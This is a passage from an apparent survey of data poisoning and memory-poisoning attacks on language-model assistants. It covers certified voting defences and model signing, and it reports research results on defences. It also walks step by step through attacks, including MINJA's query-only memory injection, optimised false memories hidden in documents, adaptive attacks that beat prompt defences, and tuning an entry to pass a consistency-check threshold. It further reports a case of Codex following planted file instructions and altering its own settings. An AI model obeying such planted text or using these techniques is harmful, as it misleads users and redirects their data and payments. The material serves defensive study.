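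This gives a certificate, a proved upper limit on the attack's success under stated assumptions. To tolerate 250 documents, the lead must exceed 500 votes. Even if every model agrees, the developer needs 501 models (or 500 if the tie-breaking rule favours the correct answer). If 80% vote for the correct answer and 20% for one other, the lead is 60% of the number of models, so the developer needs about 834. Altering an existing document counts as removing one and adding another, so it can corrupt two models.

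The certificate counts documents, so an attacker gains nothing by spreading them over many domains or accounts. It also covers backdoors. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that the guarantee still holds when the attacker adds a trigger to the question, provided the trigger wouldn't have worked on models trained without poison.

Levine and Feizi tested the method on image classification. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the certificate covered more than 500 inserted or deleted training images for at least half the test images. By the formula, that takes more than 1,000 models. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of small colour photographs, the certificate covered only nine insertions or deletions for the same share of test images. Each model learns from only a small part of the data, and harder tasks need more data per model.

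This severely restricts LLM pretraining. Splitting 260 billion tokens among 501 models gives each about 519 million. At 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio in the gibberish experiment, that is enough to train a model of 26 million parameters. The 501 models would together have as many parameters as one 13-billion-parameter model, but each would have learned from a five-hundredth of the text. If the developer gave every model 13 billion parameters, each would have 0.04 training tokens per parameter, and the developer would have to run all 501 to produce each word.

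In practice, far fewer models than the certificate requires might still help. The certificate assumes that one poisoned document gives the attacker complete control of a model, but 100 were too few to compromise any model Souly and colleagues trained. Divided among ten models, 250 poisoned documents would come to about 25 each. This is an extrapolation, because no model in that study trained on a tenth of the usual amount of text. An attacker could also respond by planting ten times as many documents.

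### Newer certificates

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) later divided the data more finely and used each sample in several models, which raises the number of poisoned samples the vote can tolerate. There may be little more to gain from voting schemes like this. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), if its conjecture holds, they are within a constant factor of the best robustness any defence can reach, as long as the models learn from data as efficiently as possible. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) certifies robustness in a different way, which its authors regard as complementary to voting.

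*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026, preprint) adapts the vote to text generation and applies it to post-training, the stage that includes fine-tuning. Text is harder to certify than an image label because each token changes the context for all later ones. An answer can also be worded in many acceptable ways, so a certificate that the output won't change at all is stricter than most users need. The paper therefore adds a certificate that the attacker can't force one particular harmful output.

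Suppose 100 models vote on the next token, with 50 votes for one harmless token, 45 for another and 5 for a harmful one. The lead is five votes, so the ordinary certificate guarantees that two poisoned examples can't change the output, but three could. Making the harmful token win would take 29 poisoned examples, because the attacker has to take votes from both harmless tokens until each has 33 and the harmful token has 34.

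Ghitu and Wicker report certificates of this kind against nine poisoned examples for more than 90% of cases, over stretches of more than 20 tokens. In tests with actual backdoor attacks, voting reduced the attack success rate from 40–48% to below 6%. Running many models for every token remains slow. Fine-tuning only part of each model makes the vote considerably faster but weakens the guarantee. The certificate covers only the data that the developer divided, so if all the models start from the same pretrained model and it contains a backdoor, they all inherit it.

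### Signing the finished model

Developers can also protect a model after training. In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) published a standard format for this, which Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe. Signers can use a key they already have or rely on Sigstore, a free signing service for software. With Sigstore, the process runs as follows:

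1. The signing tool computes a hash of every file in the release, including the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens.
2. The signer proves its identity through a login provider. The signer may be a person or an automated training job. Sigstore issues a certificate that ties a signing key to this identity for just long enough to sign one model.
3. The tool puts the hashes in a list, called a manifest, and makes one digital signature over the whole list. The signature goes into a separate file, so the model itself doesn't change.
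4. Sigstore records the signature and certificate in a log. A company can monitor the log for models that a rogue employee has signed in its name. The entry also lets users check the signature after the certificate has expired.
5. The user gives the tool the model, the signature and the identity they expect. The tool hashes the files again, compares them with the manifest, and checks the signature and the signer's identity.

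A signature check must include the signer's expected identity, because an attacker can make a valid signature under their own name. IBM signs its Granite models and gives users a command that includes the expected IBM email address.

Version 1.0 of the signing tool came out in April 2025 (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, 2025). NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025. Google has tried automatic signing on Kaggle, its site for sharing models and datasets. OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025) describes a prototype that signs each model during upload with the uploader's account identity. This is convenient, but if someone alters the weights between training and upload, the site signs the altered version. Sigstore's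 *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends signing within the training process, which closes that gap.

A valid signature shows that the files are the ones the signer signed, so checking it reveals when an attacker has replaced a model on a download site with a tampered copy. The check can't detect poisoned training data. If 250 documents gave the model a backdoor during pretraining, the backdoor was already in the weights when the signing tool hashed them, and the signature still verifies. The signer also may not have trained the model. NVIDIA's illustration of its "Signed" badge, for example, shows a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1, which users verify with NVIDIA's certificate.

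Many developers share fine-tuned adapters, small files of extra weights that change a model's behaviour. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, list backdoored adapters on sharing sites as a way to attack people who download them. An attacker can truthfully sign such an adapter as its author. Once a user merges an adapter into a model, the merged weights match neither original signature, so the user needs a new signature and a record of both parts.

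The signing projects plan to record more about a model's origins, such as its training data sources. Maruseac and colleagues are working on this with the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group that published its own paper on the subject, *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025). If somebody found poison in a Wikipedia snapshot, developers could use the signed records to quickly identify the models trained on it, though the records wouldn't show that a snapshot was clean.

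### What the security agencies recommend

In May 2025, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK issued *AI Data Security*, joint guidance for organisations that use AI. It recommends that they record where data came from in a signed, append-only database, so that nobody can alter this record unnoticed. The original data should carry a digital signature, and whoever changes it should sign the new version. Before each training run, the developer should check the database's certificate and abort the run if the check fails.

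For datasets that link to web content, the agencies adopt the remedies from the 2023 research: hashes for every item, checks at download, and random or delayed snapshots. They also say curators should periodically download their own data again and review or remove anything that has changed. They suggest requiring dataset and model suppliers to certify that their products contain no known compromised data. Such a certificate has limited value because a supplier that hasn't found the poison can still honestly sign it.

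Two pieces of the agencies' advice fit poorly with later evidence. First, they recommend adding clean data to outnumber poisoned examples so that the model "forgets" them, provided there are few poisoned examples. Five months later, Souly and colleagues found that extra clean data made little difference even when there were few. Second, the agencies treat sudden changes in a model's performance as a sign of attack and gradual ones as ordinary drift, but a backdoor need not cause either, as the benchmark scores in the command-line agent experiment showed.

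The agencies say that ordinary web crawls have no trusted curator and no original version to hash, and they consider it impractical to prescribe exact methods for filtering out malicious text. They advise organisations that can't do the necessary checking to avoid web-crawled data until a better system of trust exists. Following that advice would rule out much of the text that LLM developers train on.

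### Documents that contradict nothing

A contradiction check could catch some false claims in a large corpus, because there is so much other text to compare them with. If a planted page says that a living politician has died, thousands of other pages contradict it. But in the command-line agent experiment, when the prose-style poison used a rare string as its trigger, the attacker had invented the string, so no honest document mentions it or can contradict the poison. The gibberish documents make no claim to contradict.

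The check could instead accept a statement only if other sources repeat it. For image datasets, Carlini and colleagues suggest trusting a caption only if the same image and caption appear on many websites, and the NSA and its partners recommend the same approach for web crawls. This would reject a lone document about an invented trigger, but it would also reject an accurate page on a subject that only one person has written about. Language models learn much of their specialised knowledge from such pages.

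The rule also assumes that the sources are independent. An attacker planting a backdoor has to publish the same association many times anyway. If he puts 250 differently worded documents on 250 sites, the other 249 appear to confirm each one.

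## How false entries reach an assistant's memory

A single email can be enough to plant a false entry in an assistant's memory, whereas 100 poisoned documents were too few to plant a backdoor in the gibberish experiment. AgentPoison, a 2024 attack, required the attacker to have direct write access to the memory store, but newer attacks get the assistant to write the false entry itself. *MEMORY Wins All* (2026), a preprint, groups the routes into memory as direct access, the attacker's own queries and files, outside content that the assistant reads, and messages from other agents.

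### False entries from ordinary questions

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) showed that any user of a shared agent can plant false entries in its memory just by asking questions. The paper appeared at NeurIPS, a peer-reviewed machine-learning conference. Its attack, MINJA, works on agents that learn from past tasks by storing each question together with their own reasoning. When a new question arrives, the software retrieves the entries with the most similar questions, and the agent uses them as worked examples.

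Suppose hospital staff share an agent that looks up patient records, and the attacker wants questions about patient A to return patient B's data. The attack runs as follows:

1. The attacker asks an ordinary question about A and adds a false explanation: A's data has moved to B's record, so the agent should look there. Dong and colleagues call this addition an indication prompt.
2. The agent repeats the claim as the first step of its reasoning and looks up B. This first step is the bridging step, because it connects a question about A with an answer about B. The software stores the question and the reasoning.
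3. The attacker repeats the question with a slightly shorter explanation. The agent retrieves its earlier entry, follows it as an example and writes the same bridging step. The attacker keeps cutting until only the ordinary question remains.
4. A doctor asks about patient A. The software retrieves the attacker's entries because their questions resemble the doctor's, and the agent looks up patient B.

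The gradual shortening in step 3 matters because retrieval compares questions, and an entry that still contained the long explanation would resemble the doctor's question less. An auditor would also notice it more easily.

Dong and colleagues tested MINJA on a health-record agent, a shopping agent and their own question-answering agent, using GPT-4 and GPT-4o. On average, 98.2% of the attacker's queries produced the intended false reasoning, as did 76.8% of the victims' later questions. The rate for victims' questions ranged from 57.0% for attacks that swapped patients in one health database to 98.9% for the GPT-4o shopping agent. Performance on unrelated questions barely changed, except in the question-answering agent, where it fell by ten percentage points.

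The agents' rules for saving entries did little to stop this. Two agents stored every completed task. The shopping agent stored only tasks that satisfied the user, but here the user was the attacker.

The researchers also tested GPT-4o as a filter on incoming queries. With a prompt written for the health-record attack, it flagged 131 of 135 malicious queries on one health database, but none of the 135 aimed at the shopping agent. With a general prompt to flag anything risky, it caught 53 of the 135 malicious shopping queries, but it also flagged 34 of 50 harmless queries on the health database.

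### Legitimate entries as competition

On one health database, the health-record agent became harder to attack as its memory store filled up. Dong and colleagues mixed the attacker's queries with 25 to 100 harmless ones, and the attack's success rate fell from 68.9% to 31.1%. The rate stayed above 80% on a second health database and in the shopping agent.

In the preprint *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect. They ran MINJA against a health-record agent with an empty memory store, then with six legitimate entries already in it, two of them about the targeted patient. They also varied how many entries the agent retrieved for each question.

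| Store before the attack | Entries retrieved | Attack success, GPT-4o-mini | Attack success, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 3 | 62% | 52.94% |
| Six legitimate entries | 3 | 6.67% | 0% |
| Six legitimate entries | 5 | 20% | 13.33% |
| Six legitimate entries | 10 | 38% | 27.27% |

With GPT-4o-mini, the correct entries about the patient took up places in the context that the false ones would otherwise have filled. Llama still accepted nearly all the false instructions but kept using the right patient's number. Sunil and colleagues think the correct examples set a pattern that the model followed.

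The attacker made four queries in the tests where the agent retrieved five or ten entries. With six legitimate entries and four from the attacker, the store would have held ten, so an agent that retrieved ten would have received all of them, and the legitimate entries could not have displaced the attacker's.

Sunil and colleagues conclude that the attack would be very difficult in a real hospital system with millions of records, but they have little evidence for it. They tested one pair of patients and one question, and they retrieved entries by counting differences in spelling instead of comparing meaning. They describe 50 versions of the attack but report figures of 6.67% and 52.94%, neither of which is a possible share of 50, so some trials must be missing or counted differently. Their attacker was also weaker, using at most four queries, while Dong and colleagues used 15 for each pair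 of patients and shortened each query in several steps.

The subject of the legitimate entries probably matters more than their number. The hundred harmless queries in the MINJA tests were unrelated to the victim, and they hardly helped on two of the three datasets. A newly admitted patient or newly registered supplier has no earlier entries to compete with the attacker's.

### Documents that plant a memory for later

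Giving each user a separate store blocks MINJA unless the attacker takes over the victim's account. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, preprint, May 2026) describes an attack that works on separate stores. The user only has to give the assistant a document, web page or code repository that contains the attacker's text. This text leads the assistant to store an invented fact about the user, for example that she always wants exported files uploaded to a certain address. The entry has no effect until a later conversation makes it relevant.

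The researchers found the wording by automated search. Over many rounds, one LLM proposed a text, and another examined the failed attempts and explained what had gone wrong. This produced a template that an attacker can place in almost any document and fill with any false memory.

They also reworded the false memory so that software would retrieve it more easily. For a set Q of questions that the user might ask later, they looked for the wording m with the highest average similarity:

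(1/|Q|) · Σ sim( e(m), e(q) ), summed over every question q in Q

Here e turns a text into its embedding, and sim measures how close two embeddings are. Another LLM rejected any rewording that changed the meaning. The attacker has to guess the questions but doesn't need to see anything in the store.

The tests used 700 pairs of a document and a false memory. In 500 pairs the memory concerned preferences, beliefs or conversational behaviour, and in 200 it concerned actions such as running code or sending files. In one arrangement, the model itself wrote to the store with a memory tool. In the other, a separate program called a memory manager read the conversation and chose what to save. The table shows how often the false memory reached the store.

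| Model | Behaviour, memory tool | Behaviour, manager | Action, memory tool | Action, manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 80.4% | 97.0% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 75.0% | 91.5% | 46.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 13.6% | 6.5% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 54.2% | 67.0% | 59.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 78.8% | 81.0% | 65.0% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 86.4% | 88.5% | 82.5% |

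When an attack failed, Claude often refused openly, whereas the other models tended to ignore the attacker's text. The surrounding software explains part of the difference between models. GPT-5.5 stored far fewer false memories when the researchers presented documents and memory tools to it the way Claude's or Gemini's software does.

They then opened new conversations without the document. The memory manager retrieved the false memory for 90% to 98% of questions on a related topic and 3% to 18% of unrelated questions. Once in the context, the memory affected 42% to 85% of related conversations and 60% to 89% of related agent tasks, depending on the model. Across all stages combined, the attack succeeded in 41.0% to 73.9% of related conversations and 3.0% to 66.0% of related agent tasks.

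Pulipaka and colleagues also tried 25 attacks by hand on each of three commercial websites. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false memory in 24 cases, and Kimi in 22. They chose attacks that had already succeeded in their experiments, so the results confirm that the attack works on real products but don't measure how often a new one would succeed. Claude's 24 out of 25 is far above the 6.5% it averaged on action memories in the main tests.

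### Prompt defences against adapted attacks

The same team tested instructing the model not to save memories from outside content. A simple version of the instructions had little effect on several models, and GPT-5.4 still stored 96.8% of the false behaviour memories. The team improved the instructions with GEPA, which automatically revises a prompt over many rounds. They also combined the simple instructions with markers around all outside text, labelling it as untrusted.

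Then they repeated the search for an attack text, this time with access to the defended prompt format. The table gives the share of false behaviour memories stored through the memory tool.

| Model | GEPA instructions, original attack | GEPA instructions, adapted attack | Instructions and markers, original attack | Instructions and markers, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 2.6% | 16.0% | 26.4% |
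| GPT-5.5 | 1.2% | 15.2% | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 6.2% | 64.6% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.4% | 25.2% | 68.2% | 56.4% |

The paper's running text gives 21.8% rather than 25.2% for DeepSeek. The GEPA instructions looked almost perfect until the attacker adapted to them, and then Kimi stored nearly two-thirds of the false memories. The markers held up well on Kimi but poorly on DeepSeek. Developers therefore have to test each defence on their own model and retest it when the model changes. In a few cases the adapted attack did worse than the original, so the search evidently didn't find the best possible text, and a more persistent attacker might do better than these figures suggest.

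Another defence was a document scanner, an LLM that reads each document before the assistant does and tries to find and remove the attacker's text. The best one, built on Google's Gemma-4-26B, scored above 0.96 at locating that text. But the researchers had adapted the attack texts to get past the defensive prompts, not the scanner. An attacker who could run the same scanner might reword the text until it passed, so the score is best read as performance against an attacker who doesn't know about the scanner.

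### Four routes into the store

Dash and colleagues found four channels through which agents write to long-term memory:

- Explicit instruction. Something the agent reads tells it to save a statement, and it saves exactly that.
- Standing policy. The system prompt tells the agent to save whatever is relevant or important, and the model judges what qualifies.
- Compaction. When the context fills up or a session ends, the model condenses the conversation into a stored summary.
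- Skills. After completing a task, the agent turns the steps into a procedure that it can reuse.

They built a benchmark of 3,240 attacks in six classes and ran it on two personal agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, both using GPT-OSS-120B. In the table, "stored" is the share of attacks that put the false content into memory, and "used" is the share of stored entries that influenced a later session.

| What the attacker plants | Channel | OpenClaw: stored, used | Hermes: stored, used |
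|---|---|---|---|
| A command to remember something | Explicit instruction | 18.3%, 44.2% | 42.7%, 86.3% |
| A command that takes effect when the user says something like "yes" | Explicit instruction | 67.9%, 13.8% | 76.0%, 92.8% |
| A claim repeated so often that a summary keeps it | Compaction | 45.1%, 11.3% | 85.2%, 69.9% |
| A plain false fact that fits the saving policy | Standing policy | 8.3%, 5.9% | 64.5%, 42.1% |
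| An invented record of a past success | Standing policy | 31.7%, 11.7% | 73.3%, 35.5% |
| A task with a harmful step that becomes a skill | Skills | No such channel | 58.3%, 61.7% |

The paper's overall success rate of 50.46% is the midpoint between the averages for OpenClaw (34.25%) and Hermes (66.67%). It measures how often false entries were stored, whether or not they affected a later session. For the plain false fact, multiplying the storage rate by the rate of later effect gives the chance that an attack does both, which is 27% on Hermes and about 0.5% on OpenClaw.

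Since the model was the same, the gap comes from how the agents handle memory. Hermes saves more readily and condenses its memory at 2,200 characters, a limit an attacker can easily reach with a long text. It also loads its memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, so a false entry is always in the context. OpenClaw searches its memory only when the agent calls a search tool. These differences make Hermes better at long tasks but easier to poison. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark from November, also found large differences between memory systems in how far one poisoned observation spread and how much it affected later behaviour.

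Dash and colleagues tested only one model. For email, Slack and web pages, they gave the agent the attacker's text directly, labelled as external data, instead of having the agent fetch it. The rates on a live system could be higher or lower.

### Why plain facts pass the filters

In one of the benchmark's examples, a network guide states that standard procedure is for staff to re-enter their Wi-Fi password at a certain address, and the agent stores this as company policy. Like the supplier's false account number, the sentence contains no command for a filter to detect, and it is harmful only because the address belongs to an attacker.

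Dash and colleagues tested four prompt-injection filters on their attacks. The best, PromptArmor, uses a 70-billion-parameter LLM. It caught 84.4% of attacks with recognisable signs such as commands or heavy repetition, but only 42.5% of those without, and it flagged 1% of harmless texts. A smaller filter, PIGuard, caught 51.7% and 18.3% of the same two groups. The other two filters did no better than PromptArmor in either group and flagged about half of all harmless texts.

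Retraining PIGuard on memory attacks raised its score on the inconspicuous ones to 46.7%, but also caused more false alarms. PromptArmor did slightly worse after the researchers adapted its instructions to memory attacks. These results suggest that the detectors fail more because they lack information than because they are poorly trained.

Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in the preprint *When Agents Remember Too Much*, give an example similar to the one about the supplier's bank account. An attacker sends an email claiming that a colleague has a new address, the assistant stores the address, and the user's next message to that colleague goes to the attacker. Across five agent designs and four models, their attacks entered memory about 98% of the time and activated about 60% of the time. They attribute the high storage rate to agents keeping nearly everything they process.

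### What Microsoft observed

Microsoft found 50 prompts from 31 companies by reviewing links to AI assistants in email traffic. One was an instruction to summarise a financial blog's article and remember the blog as the assistant's main source on cryptocurrency and finance. The most aggressive prompts were attempts to save whole passages of advertising copy in the assistant's memory.

According to Microsoft, every case involved a real business, not hackers or scammers. The researchers traced the practice to free tools such as CiteMET, which provides ready-made code for adding these buttons to a website. Search Engine Land's *AI buttons* reports that several plugins now do the same and that hundreds of bloggers have tried them. Some of those buttons are labelled "Remember this site", so the reader knows what the link is for.

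Microsoft's post is good evidence that companies are attempting this, but it contains little about the results. It doesn't say how many people clicked or whether anyone received a different recommendation. It says that the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that several behaviours reported earlier no longer occur in Microsoft's Copilot. The post demonstrates the technique with a fictional website, which ends up among an assistant's saved memories, and its story of a finance chief who commits millions to the wrong supplier is also invented.

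In November 2026, David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the IT company Conscia, said in IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* that attackers don't yet use memory poisoning broadly and that most demonstrations come from security researchers. This fits Microsoft's findings, because the companies behind the buttons were advertising, not stealing. Kasabji also warned that such an attack may leave no malware or stolen password for security software to find. The small number of known attacks is therefore weak evidence that few have happened.

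Criminals have already tried something similar with files. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) describes a file that the security company Forever found on a customer's computer. The file contained instructions for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to install a malicious package, but Forever's software stopped the installation. In the company's own tests, which mostly used a harmless substitute for the package, Codex followed the instructions more than 90% of the time. Codex also changed its own settings so that every later session would run the attacker's command, which made the attack persist as a poisoned memory would, without altering a memory store.

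### What the attacks need from the write path

All the attacks on memory stores depend on software that saves content without checking where it came from. MINJA's false entries came from one user's account, but the agent treated them as general experience. In *Hidden in Memory*, a statement about the user came from a document she had only opened. The assistant then stored the statement in its own words, which hid its source.

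Checking where each entry came from could stop both attacks. The hospital could keep the agent from using one employee's entries as examples for another, and a personal assistant could save facts about its user only from messages she wrote herself. The "Summarize with AI" links would get around the second rule, because their text arrives in the user's input box. To block them, the software would have to record whether she typed the prompt or a link filled it in.

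Most of the attacks also rely on retrieval by similarity, which selects entries by topic regardless of who supplied them. An attacker who can guess the topic of a later question can word an entry to match it, as MINJA does by shortening its questions. Torres and colleagues suggest practising on a public collection of emails from the energy company Enron to learn which topics come up at work. But abandoning similarity search wouldn't solve the problem. Hermes loads its memory without search, yet its false entries took effect more often than OpenClaw's.

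A contradiction check would catch the claim that patient A's data has moved, but only if the store already held an entry with the data's location.

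## Checking new entries against stored ones: SAGE-Mem and the MemPoison tests

To compare a new entry with stored ones, software first has to turn free text into claims it can match. Designs differ, but a contradiction check generally works like this:

1. Extract the claim. The software reduces the proposed entry to a subject, an attribute and a value. An email about new bank details becomes (supplier, account number, 9920).
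2. Find related entries. It searches the memory store for the same subject and attribute, and finds (supplier, account number, 4471).
3. Judge whether the claims conflict. Different values conflict only if the attribute has one value at a time. A company pays a supplier into one account but may call it on several phone numbers. An LLM can make this judgement, or the software can apply fixed rules.
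4. Decide. If nothing conflicts, the software accepts the entry. If something does, it can reject the entry, hold it until a person confirms it, or keep both versions with their dates and sources.

Once 4471 is stored, this procedure catches an outsider's attempt to overwrite it. It misses a false first entry because step 2 has nothing to compare it with. It also blocks a genuine change of bank, since the supplier's real new number and the attacker's number produce claims of the same form.

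If the software holds the entry in step 4, somebody has to confirm the number. When an attacker has hijacked a colleague's account and the software asks that colleague, the attacker confirms it. If the software keeps both versions instead, the decision is postponed until retrieval, when the model receives two account numbers. A model that prefers the newer one will then choose the attacker's.

Step 2 is also harder than it sounds. An attacker could write "Invoices from the Leeds depot go to the account ending in 9920", and a narrow search might not connect the depot with the supplier. A broader search would connect them, but it would also pair unrelated statements.

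### Forcepoint's design: ask the user

In *Beyond Prompt Injection* (August 2026), Faizan, a researcher at the security company Forcepoint, proposes a gateway that keeps conflicting entries out of long-term storage until the user confirms them. It sits between the software that extracts memories and the store, and adds up a risk score: 30 points for phrases such as "from now on", 30 for a contact or web domain the organisation hasn't dealt with before, 20 for sensitive subjects such as banking details, and 40 for a conflict with a stored entry. In Faizan's example, the store names the corporate travel portal as the official travel provider, and hidden text on a web page names a different company, so the gateway holds the new claim for confirmation.

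Under this scoring, a changed account number for the supplier would get 60 points (40 for the conflict and 20 for the subject), whether an attacker or the supplier's own clerk sent it. A first entry would get only the 20 for the subject, plus 30 if the supplier is new to the company, whether the number is false or genuine.

The design comes from a vendor and has no published test results. Faizan's demonstration program, which he describes as a proof of concept, doesn't check for contradictions. It looks for suspicious words, and it scores entries after retrieving them, not before storing them. Any entry the user hasn't confirmed gets 25 points, a word such as "contact" or "booking" adds 25, and the program refuses to use anything with 50 or more. It would therefore refuse a harmless, unconfirmed note that Priya is the contact for catering. According to TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents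 can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*, scoring makes poisoning harder, but an agent still trusts whatever gets through.

### SAGE-Mem: evidence before belief

A system doesn't have to choose between storing a claim as true and throwing it away. SAGE-Mem, which Pandey (2026), in *Before It Persists*, describes, keeps two kinds of memory. New observations can enter as evidence, and the software promotes a claim from evidence to belief only if three conditions hold together:

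- enough evidence supports the claim;
- the supporting observations are independent of each other;
- the claim doesn't conflict with other stored content.

A gate decides which entries may enter the store, and at retrieval the software takes an entry's origin into account before letting the model rely on it.

The promotion rule improves on a plain contradiction check when the first entry is false. A single email giving 9920 for a new supplier has no independent support, so it would remain evidence. To get it promoted, the attacker would have to send the number through several channels that look unrelated, which is a Sybil attack. The rule doesn't help when a supplier really changes banks, because the new number conflicts with the old one until somebody retires the old entry, however many letters the supplier sends.

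Pandey works at the Indian Institute of Technology Roorkee and at Mem0, a company that makes memory software for agents. The paper appeared at the SCALE workshop of ICML 2026. Pandey tested the system on adversarial versions of two existing benchmarks. LoCoMo-Adv adds unsupported claims to long conversations. The original LoCoMo has ten dialogues, each with roughly 600 turns and around 200 questions, according to *SAGE* (2026), a project unrelated to SAGE-Mem. MM-BrowseComp-Adv adds claims to material that a browsing agent collects, including web text, text read from images and automatic image captions.

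The table shows results averaged over three runs. MMA and RSum are comparison systems, and MMA defends only at retrieval. The last column gives the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed under attack.

| Test | System | Attacks that entered memory | Attacks that reached retrieval | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo-Adv | MMA | 100% | 15.8% | 65.5% |
| LoCoMo-Adv | RSum | 0.4% | 0.8% | 41.0% |
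| LoCoMo-Adv | SAGE-Mem | 0.4% | at most 0.2% | 41.8% |
| Browsing, five attacks | MMA | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Browsing, five attacks | SAGE-Mem | 25.5% | 56.4% | 19.8% |
| Browsing, five attacks | BrowseGuard-Extended | 3.7% | 36.9% | 9.5% |
| Browsing, two overwrite attacks | SAGE-Mem | 64.5% | 55.2% | 17.5% |
| Browsing, two overwrite attacks | BrowseGuard | at most 0.3% | at most 0.2% | 15.3% |

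The fall from 100% to 0.4% on LoCoMo-Adv overstates SAGE-Mem's advantage, because MMA doesn't check entries when they are written and so was bound to admit them all. Contamination at retrieval is a fairer comparison, and SAGE-Mem reduced it from 15.8% to almost nothing. But RSum did nearly as well, and SAGE-Mem completed far fewer ordinary tasks than MMA. The abstract of *Before It Persists* on ICML's website gives somewhat different completion rates, 46.0% against 64.2%, for a conservative setting of the system. By either set of figures, the agent lost more than a quarter of the tasks it could otherwise complete under attack.

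On the browsing tests, SAGE-Mem let through nearly two-thirds of the attempts to overwrite an answer. Pandey then wrote BrowseGuard, a set of browsing-specific rules for writing to memory, which blocked all 388 attempts. Ordinary performance hardly changed, at 15.5% under attack and 16.0% without an attack, according to the abstract. Extending the same rules to five kinds of attack worked less well. Few attacks entered memory, but poisoned content was still retrieved in 36.9% of trials, and the agent completed half as many tasks as with SAGE-Mem. The retrieval rate may be so much higher than the write rate because one stored entry can be retrieved for many questions.

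The "at most" figures come from the rule of three. If an attack fails in all n independent trials, the true success rate p is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, because (1 − p)ⁿ drops to 0.05 when p is roughly 3/n. For 388 trials, the limit is 3 ÷ 388, or 0.8%. The published 0.3% is consistent with counting three runs of the 388 attempts as 1,164 separate trials (3 ÷ 1,164 ≈ 0.26%). If repeating an attempt usually gives the same result, those trials aren't independent and 0.8% is the safer figure.

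### MemPoison: three ways for an entry to do harm

Pandey's attacks mostly state the false claim outright. Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, a preprint from Nanjing University and an affiliate of China's State Grid, built a benchmark around attacks that don't. It has 1,227 cases at three levels:

- Single-record attacks (353 cases) put the whole false claim in one entry, such as a statement that the company's production system has moved to the attacker's web address.
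- Fragmented attacks (253 cases) spread the claim over several entries. One entry says that there are two deployment environments, another that the new one responds faster, and another gives the new one's address. Each looks harmless, and the agent combines them when it needs an address.
- Dormant attacks (621 cases) store an instruction or fact that matters only in a certain situation, for example that the end-of-month financial report should go in blind copy to an outside address.

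The researchers combined 100 everyday work situations with the three levels and three routes into memory: the user's own messages, results from tools, and messages from other agents. Software generated 12,760 variants and filtered them down to 2,575. Human reviewers accepted 842 of these unchanged, rejected 1,007 and sent 726 back for major changes, after which 385 of the 726 were kept. Most of the rejected cases were single-record attacks, often rejected because the false claim was too blatant. The benchmark therefore excludes some of the clumsy attacks that would be easiest for a filter to catch.

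Gao and colleagues ran every case on ten models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and several smaller open models. They used three types of memory. Flat chunks keep each message whole, a fact store breaks messages into single statements, and hierarchical notes keep the messages and their summaries. The software retrieved the three entries that shared the most words with each question.

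Every case ran once with clean memory and once with the attacker's entries added. The main measure, the behavioural corruption rate, is the attack success rate for the final answer, so an attack that enters the store without changing the answer doesn't count as a success.

With no defence, the average rate was 62.6%, ranging from 54.7% for GPT-4o to 66.9% for GPT-5. The rate was 67.9% with flat chunks, 63.1% with hierarchical notes and 56.6% with the fact store, which can split a false message into pieces that aren't retrieved together. With clean memory, the models answered correctly 94.4% of the time.

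Dormant attacks were the most successful, at 76.7%, followed by fragmented attacks at 51.7% and single-record attacks at 45.4%. A single-record attack usually contradicts a correct entry, and the model may receive both, which could explain why these attacks, the most openly harmful, succeeded least often.

### The consistency check and its limits

The contradiction check in these tests, which Gao and colleagues call a write-time consistency check, is much simpler than the general procedure. It doesn't extract claims or use an LLM. For a proposed entry x and a trusted stored entry m, it computes

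risk(x, m) = min(1, 0.45·a + 0.35·s + 0.20·u)

Here *a* measures how many words the two entries share, *s* marks a mismatch between structured items such as web domains, email addresses and service addresses, and *u* marks wording such as "update", "replace" or "switch". The check rejects *x* if its highest risk against any trusted entry exceeds 0.58. It treats the clean background entries as trusted from the start.

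Suppose the software also recognises account numbers as structured items. An entry that says to replace the supplier's account number with 9920 might share most of its words with the stored entry (a = 0.8), give a different number (s = 1) and contain update wording (u = 1). Its risk is 0.36 + 0.35 + 0.20 = 0.91, so the check rejects it. If the attacker reuses fewer of the stored entry's words (a = 0.5) and drops "replace" (u = 0), the risk is 0.225 + 0.35 = 0.575, just low enough to pass.

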